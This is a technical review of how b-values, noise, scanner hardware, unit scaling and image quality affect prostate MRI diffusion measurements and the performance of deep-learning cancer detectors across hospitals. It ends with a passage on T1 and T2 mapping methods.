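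Cancer tends to have a low ADC because its cells lie close together and their membranes hinder the water. In *Robustness of apparent diffusion coefficient–based lymph node classification*, Noto, Eveslage and colleagues (2023) measured 359 lymph nodes in 101 men with prostate cancer. The mean ADC was 0.77 in nodes marked as metastatic by a PET scan with a prostate cancer tracer, and 1.46 in the others. By the exponential formula, a metastatic node keeps 54% of its signal at a b-value of 800 and an ordinary node 31%. At 2,000 they keep 21% and 5%, so the metastatic node is four times as bright as the ordinary one, compared with less than twice as bright at 800. A high b-value therefore makes cancer stand out, but it leaves little signal to measure.

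Earlier studies found that ADC falls as prostate cancers become more aggressive. *Correlation between ADC, ADC ratio, and Gleason Grade group*, a study of men scanned on different machines before surgery, found no such relationship. The readers' measurements agreed well, so careless measurement can't explain the result. Differences between scanners might explain it, but the study was also small and included only men with significant cancers, which narrows the range of ADC values.

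### One tissue, several ADC values

Real tissue doesn't follow a single exponential. Blood moving through capillaries, for example, loses its signal at very low b-values. Take a voxel in which a tenth of the signal comes from such fast-moving water and the rest from water in the tissue:

S(b) = 0.1·e^(−0.010b) + 0.9·e^(−0.0012b)

At b-values of 0 and 800, the signals are 1 and 0.345, so the ADC is ln(1/0.345)/800, or 0.00133 mm²/s. Other pairs of b-values give other answers for the same voxel:

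| b-values | Signal at the lower b-value | Signal at the higher b-value | ADC (10⁻³ mm²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 800 | 1.000 | 0.345 | 1.33 |
| 50 and 800 | 0.908 | 0.345 | 1.29 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.835 | 0.271 | 1.25 |
| 200 and 2,000 | 0.721 | 0.082 | 1.21 |

Pairs that start at a higher b-value include less of the signal from blood, so their ADCs are closer to the tissue water's 1.2. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via a Unified Model*, summarize the PI-RADS advice for ADC maps as one b-value of 0 to 100, preferably at least 50, and another of 800 to 1,000. The first three rows of the table all follow this advice, but their ADCs still differ by 6%.

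PI-RADS also calls for an image at a b-value of at least 1,400, on which cancers are easiest to spot. A hospital can measure this image or have software compute it by extending the exponential curve from lower b-values. In the example, the measured signal at a b-value of 2,000 is 0.082 and the signal computed from b-values of 50 and 800 is 0.073, so the measured image is 12% brighter. The gap can be wider in real tissue, because at high b-values the signal falls more slowly than an exponential, an effect called diffusion kurtosis.

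Noise widens this gap further. An MRI image stores only the size of the signal, which can't be negative, so noise makes very faint voxels brighter on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the signal at a b-value of 0, it raises the average signal at 2,000 from 0.082 to about 0.099, and the ADC from the pair 200 and 2,000 drops from 1.21 to 1.11. The ADC from 50 and 800 drops by only 1%. Stronger gradients don't remove the problem. *Acquisition image quality and PI-RADS agreement of ultrahigh gradient DWI* (2026) reports that prostate images from a scanner with unusually strong gradients fell from good quality at 1,500 to non-diagnostic at 4,500.

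### Scanners, phantoms and software

Two scanners set to the same b-values may not deliver them exactly. The b-value depends on the square of the gradient strength, so a gradient that is 1.5% too strong raises the true b-value, and with it the measured ADC, by 3%. Gradient strength also varies with distance from the centre of the magnet. In *Toward uniform implementation of parametric map Digital Imaging and Communication in Medicine* (2017), Malyarenko, Fedorov and colleagues expected differences of up to 3% for this reason between Siemens, GE and Philips scanners that had scanned a phantom, a container of liquids with known ADC values.

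Phantom measurements vary with temperature, because water diffuses 2 to 3% faster for each extra degree. Hwang, Yung and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization of temperature effects for quality assurance*, scanned one phantom on eight Siemens scanners, four at 1.5T and four at 3T, using their hospital network's prostate protocols. The phantom's temperature ranged from 18.9 to 21.6 °C. For liquids with ADC values like those of tissue, the standard deviation between scanners was up to 5.0% of the mean, and correcting for temperature reduced this to 3.4%. A prostate stays near 37 °C, so temperature hardly affects patients' scans, but an uncorrected phantom test can lead a hospital to conclude that a working scanner is faulty.

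*Multi-institution longitudinal apparent diffusion coefficient measurements in a diffusion weighted imaging phantom* followed six scanners at four institutions for 18 months and found 95% limits of 0.07, or 9%, for errors in ADC. The choice of software matters less. *Multisite concordance of apparent diffusion coefficient measurements* found that most programs differed by less than 0.1% when they used two b-values. With four b-values, differences reached 2.8% in breast scans, depending on how the program fitted the curve.

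Measurements vary much more in patients than in phantoms. Noto and colleagues scanned 13 men on a Philips and a Siemens 3T scanner, using b-values of 0, 50, 400 and 800 on both, and compared the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) of 86 lymph nodes. The average difference between scanners was 0.002, but the limits of agreement for a single node were ±0.35, or 29%. In a phantom, the same two scanners agreed almost perfectly.

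Much of that scatter would appear without any change of scanner. Zhang, Neelsen and colleagues scanned 43 patients twice in one day (*Same-day repeatability and between-sequence reproducibility of mean ADC in PI-RADS lesions*), and Rogers, Singh and colleagues (2023) also ran repeat scans (*Test-retest repeatability of ADC in prostate using the multi b-Value VERDICT acquisition*). Pooled results from such studies suggest that a prostate lesion's ADC must change by about 27% between two scans on the same machine before the change is likely to be real. Lymph nodes are not prostate lesions, but the similar figures suggest that using a second scanner with the same b-values adds little error beyond that of repeating a scan.

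The scatter also does little harm when the two tissues have very different values. Metastatic and ordinary nodes differed by 0.69 on average, twice the limits of agreement. When Noto and colleagues simulated the variation between scanners and readers, the AUC for telling the nodes apart fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

### Unit errors in stored maps

Software can introduce much larger errors by misreading the numbers in a file. Scanners usually store ADC maps as whole numbers, so they first multiply the small ADC values by a scale factor. Malyarenko and colleagues gave ten research sites the same phantom scans and asked each to make ADC maps. Six programs stored an ADC of 1.0 as 1,000 and the other four as roughly 10,000. Three of the ten left the scale for converting the values back out of the header or set it to 1, and another recorded a number to divide by instead of one to multiply by.

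A detector that divides every ADC map by 3,000, like the one in Li's study, would receive 0.43 for an ADC of 1.3 stored as 1,300 and 4.3 for the same ADC stored as 13,000. Z-scoring the map would remove this tenfold difference, but it would also discard the patient's absolute ADC, which is the main advantage of a map in physical units.

Differences in scale also affect ADC values. In *Quantifying multi‐institutional ADC measurement variability of 1.5 T MR‐Linacs*, a study of machines that combine MRI with radiotherapy, the researchers had to reconcile maps in µm²/s with others in µm²/ms, which differ by a factor of 1,000. They also repeat the advice to undo any scaling of the images before calculating ADC, especially on Philips scanners. If a program overlooks a factor of 2 between the images at b-values of 50 and 800 s/mm², the ADC shifts by ln 2/750, or 0.92 µm²/ms, which would turn the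 1.29 in the example into 0.37 or 2.22.

*CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a study at University College London Hospitals, describes a check for scaling errors. The team converts every ADC map to the same unit and excludes any whose scale it can't work out. A program then outlines the prostate and calculates the median ADC inside it for each scanner. A median well outside 1.0 to 1.8 suggests a scaling error, because differences between patients wouldn't shift a whole scanner's median by a factor of ten.

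The check is simple and needs no phantom, but the accepted range is wide. If the true median is 1.4, a scanner that reads 20% too low gives 1.12 and passes, so the check would miss the effects of b-value choice, noise and gradient error. Huang and colleagues also record whether each high-b image was measured or computed, so they could look separately for differences between the two.

### A detector tested on 34 combinations of b-values

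Li and colleagues tested how much b-values matter to a cancer detector, using scans of 5,150 men from nine centres. Some men had images at several b-values, and the team treated each pair of low and high b-value images as a separate sample, which gave 14,191 samples with 34 b-value combinations. They calculated their own ADC maps instead of using the vendors', which avoids differences in how vendors store them. From each pair they also computed an image at a b-value of 2,000. *Autonomous Detection and Classification of PI-RADS Lesions in an MRI Screening Population* describes an earlier Siemens prototype that does the same, assuming this eliminates differences in b-value between hospitals.

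The detector uses the T2-weighted image, the ADC map, the b=2,000 image and an outline of the prostate to mark suspicious areas. The team trained it on 3,458 men, using the pair of b-values closest to 50 and 1,000 for each man, and tested it on 1,692 others. A man counted as positive if radiologists had scored a lesion as PI-RADS 3 or higher.

They then tried two remedies. One was to retrain the detector on every available pair of b-values. The other left the detector alone and changed the images. Two generative networks, one for ADC maps and one for the images at 2,000, received each image along with its b-values and redrew it in the style of a scan at 50 and 800. These are the AUCs for six of the nine groups of b-values and for the whole test set:

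| Low b-value | High b-value | Original images | Retrained detector | Converted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 800–1,000 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 150–200 | 800–1,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 150–200 | 1,500 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 50–100 | 600–750 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50–100 | 1,200–1,600 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 150–200 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| All groups | | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

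In the worst group, which had 361 test cases, the detector did no better than guessing on the original images. At a threshold that allowed an average of one false mark per man, it found 23% of the lesions in that group before the images were converted and 60% afterwards.

The high b-value seems to be the main problem, since a low b-value of 150 or 200 did no obvious harm when the high one was 800 to 1,000. The detector was trained on images at a b-value of 2,000 that software had mostly computed from much lower b-values. In the worst group, the curve used to compute the image passes through a real measurement at 2,000, so the result is in effect a measured image, with the extra brightness from kurtosis and noise. Recomputing every scan at the same b-value therefore did not make the scans alike.

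Retraining the detector on all the pairs helped the worst group somewhat but lowered the AUC on standard scans from 0.83 to 0.78. Conversion may have worked better partly because the generative networks, unlike the retrained detector, received information about which b-values a scan had used.

### Whether the b-values caused the failure

The scores before and after conversion come from the same men, radiologists' grades and detector. If the worst group had scored 0.49 because its men had smaller tumours or its radiologists graded unusually, converting the images would not have fixed those problems. The original images must have contained signs of the lesions that the detector could not use, so acquisition shift is the most likely cause of most of the failure. Conversion also does not seem to make every scan easier to read, since the score for the standard scans stayed at 0.83.

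The generative networks might still have helped for reasons largely unrelated to b-values. During training, they received feedback from the detector on the labelled scans, so they could have learned to highlight the features it responds to. A test by Li and colleagues makes this unlikely to be the main effect. Converting only the images with a b-value of 2,000 raised the worst group's AUC to 0.70, and a simpler generative network trained without this feedback already reached 0.67.

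The scans also differed in manufacturer. Every training scan came from a Siemens scanner, while 777 of the 1,692 test patients had GE scans. Li and colleagues don't break the b-value groups down by manufacturer. If most of the worst group came from a centre with GE scanners, the manufacturer could explain some of the original failure. The men in the two groups also differ, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap, from 0.76 to 0.83, comes from the images.

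Some of the test patients had images at six b-values, so the team could have run a cleaner test by applying the detector to two pairs of b-values from the same man and comparing the results. For these men they report only how similar the images were. The images at 2,000 from the pair 200 and 2,000 had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.2 dB against those computed from 50 and 800, and conversion raised it to 31.2 dB. But the original images at 2,000 were measured, so conversion makes a real measurement look like an extrapolation. That suits this detector but doesn't make the image more accurate, and a radiologist would have good reason to prefer the original.

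Another limitation is that the reference grades are PI-RADS scores, which are radiologists' judgements and not biopsy results. An AUC of 0.76 measures agreement with radiologists, who often disagree with one another, and many lesions with a score of 3 turn out to be harmless. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. Radiologists at University College London Hospitals use a Likert scale, also from 1 to 5, and may take blood tests and earlier biopsies into account when scoring.

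Conversion did not improve the AUC in the group with high b-values of 600 to 750, which had only 53 training samples. The reported drop was from 0.71 to 0.66, but a supplementary table also gives 0.66 for the original images, so conversion may have made no difference. Li and colleagues advise using the original images when a hospital's b-values are close to those in the training data.

### Distortion near the rectum and automatic grading

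Air in the rectum distorts fast diffusion scans of the prostate, as air in the sinuses does in scans of the brain. The rectum is right next to the peripheral zone, so part of the gland can appear stretched, squashed or in the wrong place. A detector that lines up the ADC map with the T2-weighted image voxel by voxel may then combine signals from two different pieces of tissue.

Kanakis and colleagues corrected this distortion after removing noise and ringing (false ripples near sharp edges). They used 268 cases from the public fastMRI collection, all from one 3T Siemens scanner with b-values of 50 and 1,000. The collection includes raw data, so they could process the 48 separate diffusion images per man that a scanner normally averages. A program shifted the diffusion images along the front-to-back direction to match them to the T2-weighted scan. The match improved in 74% of cases by one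 measure and 79% by another. The method moves signal back to the right place but can't restore signal that the uneven field has destroyed or piled up in one spot.

Removing noise and ringing barely changed how slices ranked by average ADC, with correlations of about 0.99. After distortion correction, the correlation with the earlier versions fell to about 0.90. The distribution of ADC values shifted by 0.15 between the unprocessed and fully processed scans, a shift that Kanakis and colleagues consider clinically significant. However, they fitted the unprocessed ADC to the 48 separate images, while hospitals normally use averaged images. Compared with averaged images, the shift was only 0.06, less than the 0.08 difference between the first and third rows of the b-value example.

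They also trained a network on each version of the scans to sort men into PI-RADS 1–2, 3 and 4–5. The AUC per patient was highest in all three classes with the full set of corrections, but the share of men with a score of 4 or 5 that the network recognized followed no clear pattern:

| Corrections | PI-RADS 4–5 recognized | Other men correctly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 95% |
| Noise | 37% | 81% |
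| Noise and ringing | 25% | 85% |
| Noise, ringing and distortion | 31% | 84% |

The test set had only about 54 men, so these percentages are very uncertain, and the networks missed most high-risk men regardless of preprocessing. The experiment is stronger evidence that preprocessing changes automatic grades than that it improves them.

Kanakis and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same version of the scans, but a hospital that buys a detector usually can't arrange this. If the hospital later switched on distortion correction, the detector would receive ADC maps that differ from its training data, as happened in Li's study, though probably by much less. They did not run one fixed network on all the versions, which would have measured that effect.

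## Prostate cancer detectors tested across hospitals

In *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm*, Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024) tested a cancer detector that reads T2-weighted and diffusion images. They ran it on two prostate MRI scans from each of 201 men, one from an outside hospital and a later one from the US National Cancer Institute. A radiologist had listed 375 suspicious lesions, and the detector found 56% of them on the institute's scans but only 40% on the outside scans. Biopsies showed that 89 of the lesions were clinically significant cancer, and the detector found 70 of these (79%) on the institute's scans and 54 (61%) on the outside scans.

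Both scans show the same men, so age, gland size and the share of men with cancer can't explain why the detector's results differed. But the outside scan always came first, by a median of 182 days and by more than a year for a quarter of the men. A tumour that grew in that time would be easier to find on the second scan, and the detector did find more of the significant cancers on the outside scans when the interval was shorter. Most prostate cancers grow slowly, however, so growth probably explains only part of the difference.

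The reference also favoured the institute's scans, because the radiologist had listed the lesions from them. A lesion visible only on the institute's scan counted as a miss on the outside scan, and a lesion visible only on the outside scan was not listed. Some men may also have been rescanned because their outside scan was hard to read, which would make the outside scans worse than those hospitals' usual ones. Detection rates also leave out false alarms, so part of the gain on the institute's scans could come from the detector marking more spots there.

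### The same manufacturer at other hospitals

In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, Netzer, Eith and colleagues (2023) tested a network trained on 806 examinations from Heidelberg. The test groups were other men from Heidelberg, men from Düsseldorf and part of the Dutch PROSTATEx collection. All the training and test examinations came from Siemens scanners. About half the men in each test group had significant cancer, defined as a Gleason grade group of 2 or higher on the pathologists' scale of 1 to 5. The team chose the Heidelberg test group to match the PI-RADS scores in Düsseldorf.

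| | Heidelberg | Düsseldorf | PROSTATEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 250 | 250 | 140 |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Specificity at 95% sensitivity | 44% | 30% | 43% |
| Specificity at 90% sensitivity | 71% | 50% | 49% |

At 90% sensitivity, meaning it caught 90% of men with significant cancer, the network wrongly flagged 29 of every 100 men without significant cancer in Heidelberg and 50 in Düsseldorf, a statistically significant difference. The differences in AUC were not significant, and Netzer and colleagues conclude that the network transfers well. But their confidence intervals are consistent with a true AUC gap between Heidelberg and Düsseldorf of anywhere from about zero to 0.14, so the test can't rule out a substantial loss.

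Part of the gap may come from differences in the biopsies. Urologists in Heidelberg took a median of 25 samples spread across the gland, plus about five from each suspicious spot. Those in Düsseldorf took 12 across the gland, plus samples from the suspicious spots. A biopsy with fewer samples misses more cancers, and when the network flagged a man whose cancer the biopsy had missed, that counted as a false alarm.

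The protocols also differed. The network received the diffusion image with the highest available b-value, which was 1,500 in Heidelberg and 800 in PROSTATEx. This mismatch reduced performance far less than the one in Li's study, where a detector's performance fell to chance.

Netzer and colleagues used each group's biopsy results to set its threshold for flagging a man. A hospital that kept the Heidelberg threshold could get a quite different sensitivity, so they advise calibrating the network at each hospital.

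### A commercial detector at six British hospitals

*AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested Prostate Intelligence (Pi), a product of the British company Lucida Medical that is approved for sale in Europe. The study used scans of 252 men, 42 from each of six hospitals, made on six scanners from two manufacturers at 1.5T and 3T. Pi gives each man a risk score from 1 to 5, and the researchers had fixed the threshold at 3.5 in advance. Pi's overall AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the radiologists who had originally read the scans with the support of a clinical team.

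| Hospital | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 100% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 82% | 74% |
| 4 (no scans used in training) | 0.92 | 93% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 93% | 71% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 100% | 23% |

At hospital 6, Pi ranked the men almost as well as at hospital 5, but it wrongly flagged about 24 of the 31 men without significant cancer. Its scores there seem to have been high for nearly everyone, so a higher threshold would probably remove many of the false alarms. Giganti and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for hospitals 3 and 6 to allow for differences in equipment and protocol.

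Choosing a local threshold takes many biopsy results, though. Hospital 6 had only about 11 men with significant cancer in the test. A threshold that catches only 76% of cancers in the long run would still catch all 11 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on so few men doesn't show that the threshold is safe.

Several features of the study make its results look better than a hospital should expect. Lucida Medical paid for it, and at least one author is affiliated with the company. Five of the six hospitals had supplied older scans for training, so only hospital 4 was an external test. The researchers also left out poor-quality scans and any not made with a hospital's preferred scanner and protocol.

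The comparison with radiologists, however, put Pi at a disadvantage. Nearly half the men had no biopsy because their radiologist had seen nothing suspicious, and the study counted them as free of significant cancer. If Pi detected a cancer that the radiologist had missed in one of these men, the study counted the detection as a false alarm.

Hall (2026), in *Can AI Bolster Prostate Biopsy Efficiency?*, reports a later test of a newer version of Pi. Like the earlier test, it included 252 men with an average age of 67.3. These are probably the same men, so the test adds little evidence about other hospitals.

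### How the choice of patients changes the AUC

*Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm* (Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues, 2026) tested XProstate, a Siemens research prototype, on 202 men from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. XProstate was trained on 2,170 MRI exams from eight academic institutions. Some test scans used an endorectal coil, but no training scans did. XProstate outlines regions and gives them a suspicion score, and it also produces a heat map of suspicion across the whole gland. The AUC was 0.76 for the heat map and 0.71 for the regions.

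These figures are far below Pi's 0.91, but the radiologists' AUC was also much lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.95 in the British study. Shea and colleagues included only men in whom a radiologist had marked a suspicious target, while the British study also included many men with clean scans, in whom cancer is easier to rule out. The two AUCs therefore can't be used to rank the products. The prototype did about as well as radiologists on unfamiliar scans, but the study had no matching group from a training hospital, so it can't show whether the prototype had lost any accuracy.

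Shea and colleagues write that none of the more than 30 studies since the PROSTATEx challenge had combined outside data with this kind of biopsy evidence, but the Düsseldorf test seems to have done so three years earlier.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, reports that Emily Knott and colleagues tested a commercial Siemens detector on 600 men scanned at 3T before a biopsy. The detector's AUC varied with the reason for the scan. It was 0.83 in men who had never had a biopsy, 0.82 in men with an earlier negative one, and 0.71 in men under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a known cancer instead of treating it.

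Many men under surveillance have a visible tumour, and determining whether it has become dangerous is harder for the detector than finding it. The drop of 0.12 is larger than the gap between Heidelberg and Düsseldorf, so a hospital that monitors many such men could see poor results even if its scanner suits the software.

### From two manufacturers to six

The largest project in this field, the PI-CAI study, began with 10,207 examinations made on Siemens and Philips scanners at four centres in the Netherlands and Norway. It was published as *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI* (2024). Its detector, PI-CAI-1, combines the five best algorithms that teams had developed for the study. As well as the images, it uses each man's age, prostate volume and level of PSA, a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer.

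PI-CAI-1 outperformed a group of 62 radiologists on 400 examinations. Radboudumc, the Dutch hospital that coordinated the study, reports in *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists* (2024) that the AI raised half as many false alarms. But three of the four test centres had also supplied the training scans, so the test was mostly not external.

Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, describe the successor, PI-CAI-2B, which updates one of the five algorithms and takes 4 to 7 minutes per case instead of about 30. They trained it on the old 9,107 training examinations and 9,264 new ones. The new data came from 22 cities in Europe, Asia, North America and Africa, and from 34 types of scanner made by six manufacturers (Siemens, Philips, GE, Canon, AGFA and United Imaging).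 The protocol includes a comparison of the two detectors on 1,000 held-out examinations. Even if PI-CAI-2B performed clearly better, the comparison would not isolate the effect of adding manufacturers, because the training set also doubled in size and the network changed.

The external test, SCARLET-1, used men from three clinical trials at hospitals that had supplied no training data. It appeared in the journal *Radiology* in October 2026. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, gives the AUCs:

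| Trial | Men | Who they were | Scanner manufacturers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | Men with suspected cancer, 18 cities | Siemens, Philips, GE | 0.86 |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | Screening, Stockholm | Siemens, GE | 0.89 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | Screening, London area | Siemens | 0.84 |

The result is strong for a detector tested at new hospitals, and the three trials differ little. But all three manufacturers in the test were in the training data, so SCARLET-1 doesn't measure how well PI-CAI-2B works on scanners from other manufacturers.

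Saha and colleagues mainly measured how often the software agreed with the final diagnosis, which came from a biopsy where one existed and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists. AUC was a secondary measure because most men with clean scans never have a biopsy, so the software's results for them can't be confirmed with certainty. In PRIME, the software agreed with the final diagnosis in 83.0% of men, compared with 67.4% for an average radiologist.

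Under the protocol, the radiologists' figure is an estimate from the 62 readers in the earlier PI-CAI study, adjusted for the share of men with cancer. It does not measure the performance of the doctors who read the PRIME scans. High agreement is easy to reach in screening because few men have significant cancer, so calling every scan negative would match most diagnoses.

In the two screening trials, the same kind of high-specificity threshold had opposite effects on unnecessary biopsies. In Stockholm, the software found 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it would have cut unnecessary biopsies by 19% and found a similar number of cancers. Differences between the scanners could have contributed, but so could differences between the radiologists, since the software compares worse on false alarms where local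 radiologists rarely raise them. HospiMedica's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) describes PARADIGM, an international trial that will compare AI with radiologists on new patients instead of old scans.

### How much the hospitals in SCARLET-1 really differed

PI-CAI-2B performed excellently at 32% of the hospitals, averagely at 40% and less accurately at 28%, according to *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat* (Van den Elsen, 2026). *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the paper, lists 25 sites and defines the highest group as an AUC of 0.90 or more and the lowest as an AUC below 0.80. Together, these figures put eight sites in the highest group and seven in the lowest.

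Much of this spread could be chance. Eighteen of the 20 cities in the external test belonged to PRIME, which averaged only 26 men per city. If the software's true AUC were 0.86 everywhere, the AUC measured at a site with 26 men, eight of them with significant cancer, would have a standard error of about 0.09. Chance alone would then put roughly a quarter of such sites below 0.80 and a third at 0.90 or above, close to the reported shares. The few large screening sites would vary less. The software may really perform worse at some hospitals, but the reported shares are weak evidence of it.

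A comparison that pools men from many sites is less vulnerable to this problem. According to Yesil, the AUC was 0.88 on good scans and 0.78 on poor ones, while differences in age, ethnicity, cancer location and baseline risk changed it by only about 0.02. The researchers had planned the comparison by image quality in the protocol, before seeing the results. But poor scans also make the reference less reliable, so Yesil goes too far in calling quality the decisive factor. When a man had no biopsy, the expert radiologists had to judge him from the same poor images, and if they missed a cancer that the software flagged, it counted as a false alarm.

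### Outlining the prostate

Many detectors begin by outlining the prostate, so that they can crop the images around it. Doctors also divide the PSA level by the gland's volume to judge a man's risk, so errors in the outline can affect that calculation too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical utility analysis of a prostate zonal segmentation model*, trained nnU-Net on T2-weighted scans of 223 men from a single 3T GE scanner. It outlined the peripheral zone and the central gland, which is the rest of the prostate. These are the Dice scores:

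| Test scans | Men | Central gland | Peripheral zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same scanner | 93 | 0.909 | 0.844 |
| PROSTATEx, two types of 3T Siemens scanner | 141 | 0.889 | 0.755 |
| Two other centres, eight scanners, three manufacturers | 59 | 0.869 | 0.764 |

The Dice score fell only a little for the central gland but by 0.08 to 0.09 for the peripheral zone. Even so, on 50 of the PROSTATEx scans, the network outlined the peripheral zone better than a junior radiologist did (Dice 0.769 against 0.706).

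Xu and colleagues used a regression to look for what affected Dice scores in the group from two other centres. Scores for both the peripheral zone and the central gland were higher on GE scanners, the make the network had trained on. If the regression used the usual logit scale, the effect in the peripheral zone would raise a Dice score of 0.74 on other makes to about 0.83 on GE. Scores for the central gland were also higher at 3T than at 1.5T, but field strength had no clear effect on the peripheral zone.

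The regression tested 13 factors in only 59 men, which makes chance findings likely, and the manufacturer effect in the peripheral zone was barely significant (p = 0.040). These men also had advanced cancer, with a median PSA of 81 ng/mL compared with 9.4 in the training group. The PROSTATEx result doesn't isolate the manufacturer's effect either, because the hospital, patients and protocol also changed. Gland shape had a more certain effect. A large central gland can squeeze the peripheral zone into a thin strip that is hard to outline.

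### Manufacturer or image quality

The manufacturer seems to matter for a network trained on one make of scanner. The evidence includes Xu's outlines and the large loss that Guo and colleagues measured in their prostate networks. The evidence is much weaker for detectors trained on several makes. Karagoz and colleagues (2023), in *Anatomically guided self-adapting Deep Neural Network*, found no drop in their cancer detector's performance on outside scans from several centres and manufacturers, and further training on some of the new data did not improve it. In the Düsseldorf test, specificity fell even though the manufacturer was the same, so a shared make does not guarantee equal results.

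Several findings support image quality as an explanation for the lower detection rate on outside scans. Yilmaz and colleagues had a radiologist rate the quality of these scans, and the detector found more lesions where the diffusion images were better, with an odds ratio of 1.53. If that ratio applies to one step on the quality scale, a one-step improvement would raise the detection rate on outside scans from 40% to about 50%, more than half the way to the 56% on the institute's scans. The reference standard came from the institute's scans, so poor outside scans could not make it less accurate, whereas in SCARLET-1 they could. For the 89 significant cancers, however, the analysis linked detection only to lesion size and the time between scans. Either image quality matters less for these cancers or there were too few of them to show its effect.

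In Netzer's study, some Düsseldorf men had two diffusion scans, one with the single-shot sequence and one with a readout-segmented sequence, which collects the data in pieces and usually distorts the prostate less. The network did slightly better on the segmented scans, although it had been trained on a different sequence. This goes against the idea that a network always does best on the kind of image it was trained on.

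Radiologists also do worse on poor scans. In a 2026 *Radiology* study of nearly 12,500 prostate examinations from one centre, their accuracy for significant cancer was 77% at low image quality and 85% at high quality, according to AuntMinnie. A detector that does worse on low-quality scans may do so because the images contain too little information, in which case retraining it on scans from more manufacturers would not help.

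Scan quality depends partly on the manufacturer, because the magnet, the coil and the vendor's reconstruction all affect how clear a scan is. But it also depends on gas in the rectum, movement and the operator's choice of settings, which vary between men scanned on the same machine. To separate the effects of quality and manufacturer, researchers would need good and poor scans from both familiar and unfamiliar makes. If the AUC on good scans were the same for both groups of makes, quality would be the better explanation. None of the studies above reports this comparison.

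A hospital that wants to screen out poor scans also needs a reliable way to grade them, usually the Prostate Imaging Quality score (PI-QUAL). *Real world inter-rater agreement of PI-QUAL version 2* (2026) found that radiologists agreed poorly when they applied its technical criteria strictly, and moderately when they judged the images by eye. Scans with higher scores did lead to fewer indeterminate PI-RADS 3 findings, so the score is useful. The program in the study that AuntMinnie describes may be more consistent, since it separated low-quality from high-quality images with an AUC of 0.99, but its data came from a single centre, and it also needs to be accurate on other hospitals' scans.

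## Measuring tissue properties instead of recording weighted images

Most of the networks described so far take weighted images as input, and most remedies for scanner differences change those images or the network after the scan. Quantitative MRI instead changes how the scan is done. The scanner takes several images of the same tissue with different settings, and software fits the signal equation to them to calculate T1, T2 and proton density in every voxel. Because the resulting maps are in physical units, the operator's choice of TR and TE and the coil's sensitivity should no longer affect the values. ADC maps use the same approach, but their values still depend on each hospital's b-values, so the independence of T1 and T2 maps from scanner settings also needs testing.

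### Solving the signal equation

Take the white matter from the spin-echo example at 3T. With a TR of 500 ms, its brightness was 22.9 at a TE of 15 ms and 7.7 at a TE of 90 ms, which gives two equations:

22.9 = A · e^(−15/T2)

7.7 = A · e^(−90/T2)

A stands for everything that TE doesn't affect, namely k · PD · (1 − e^(−TR/T1)), and it is the same in both images. The two unknowns are A and T2. Dividing one equation by the other removes A, so

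T2 = (90 − 15) / ln(22.9 / 7.7) = 69 ms

which is the value the example started from. The calculation works whatever the scaling factor k is.

Measuring T1 requires one more image. With TE at 15 ms and TR doubled to 1,000 ms, the white matter would have a brightness of 37.3. Dividing this by 22.9, the brightness at a TR of 500 ms, gives 1 + e^(−500/T1), so T1 is about 1,080 ms, close to the 1,084 ms in the example. The equation then gives k · PD but can't separate k from PD, so software has to assume a reference value. *Quantitative Multi-Parameter Mapping Optimized for the Clinical Routine* describes maps that set white matter to a proton density of 69%, and this scaling may make the maps look more consistent than they are. Real images are also noisy, so most protocols take more images than there are unknowns and find the best fit.

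### The main methods and their scan times

The reference method for T1 is inversion recovery, which inverts the magnetization and takes images at several inversion times. *Determining the longitudinal accuracy and reproducibility of T1 and T2* uses ten inversion times and a TR of 4.5 seconds. At one line of k-space per repetition, a single 256-line image would take 19 minutes and all ten would take more than three hours. Collecting several lines per repetition shortens the scan, but the method is still too slow for whole organs.

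The variable flip angle method is much faster. It takes gradient-echo images at two or more flip angles α, whose signal is

S = A · sin α · (1 − E) / (1 − E · cos α), with E = e^(−TR/T1)

Two flip angles are enough to calculate A and T1. *Controlled saturation magnetization transfer for reproducible multivendor variable flip angle T1* (Teixeira, Neji and colleagues, 2019) used a TR of 7 ms and 1 mm voxels. With 256 × 176 lines, each flip angle takes 5.3 minutes, or 2.6 minutes with the study's twofold acceleration. The method is sensitive to flip angle errors because the calculated T1 grows with roughly the square of the true flip angle. If the true angle is 20% larger than the nominal one, T1 comes out about 44% too long. Deviations of up to 20% are common at 3T (Griesler, Stebani and colleagues, 2026, *OpenMRF*), so a good protocol also maps the transmit field.

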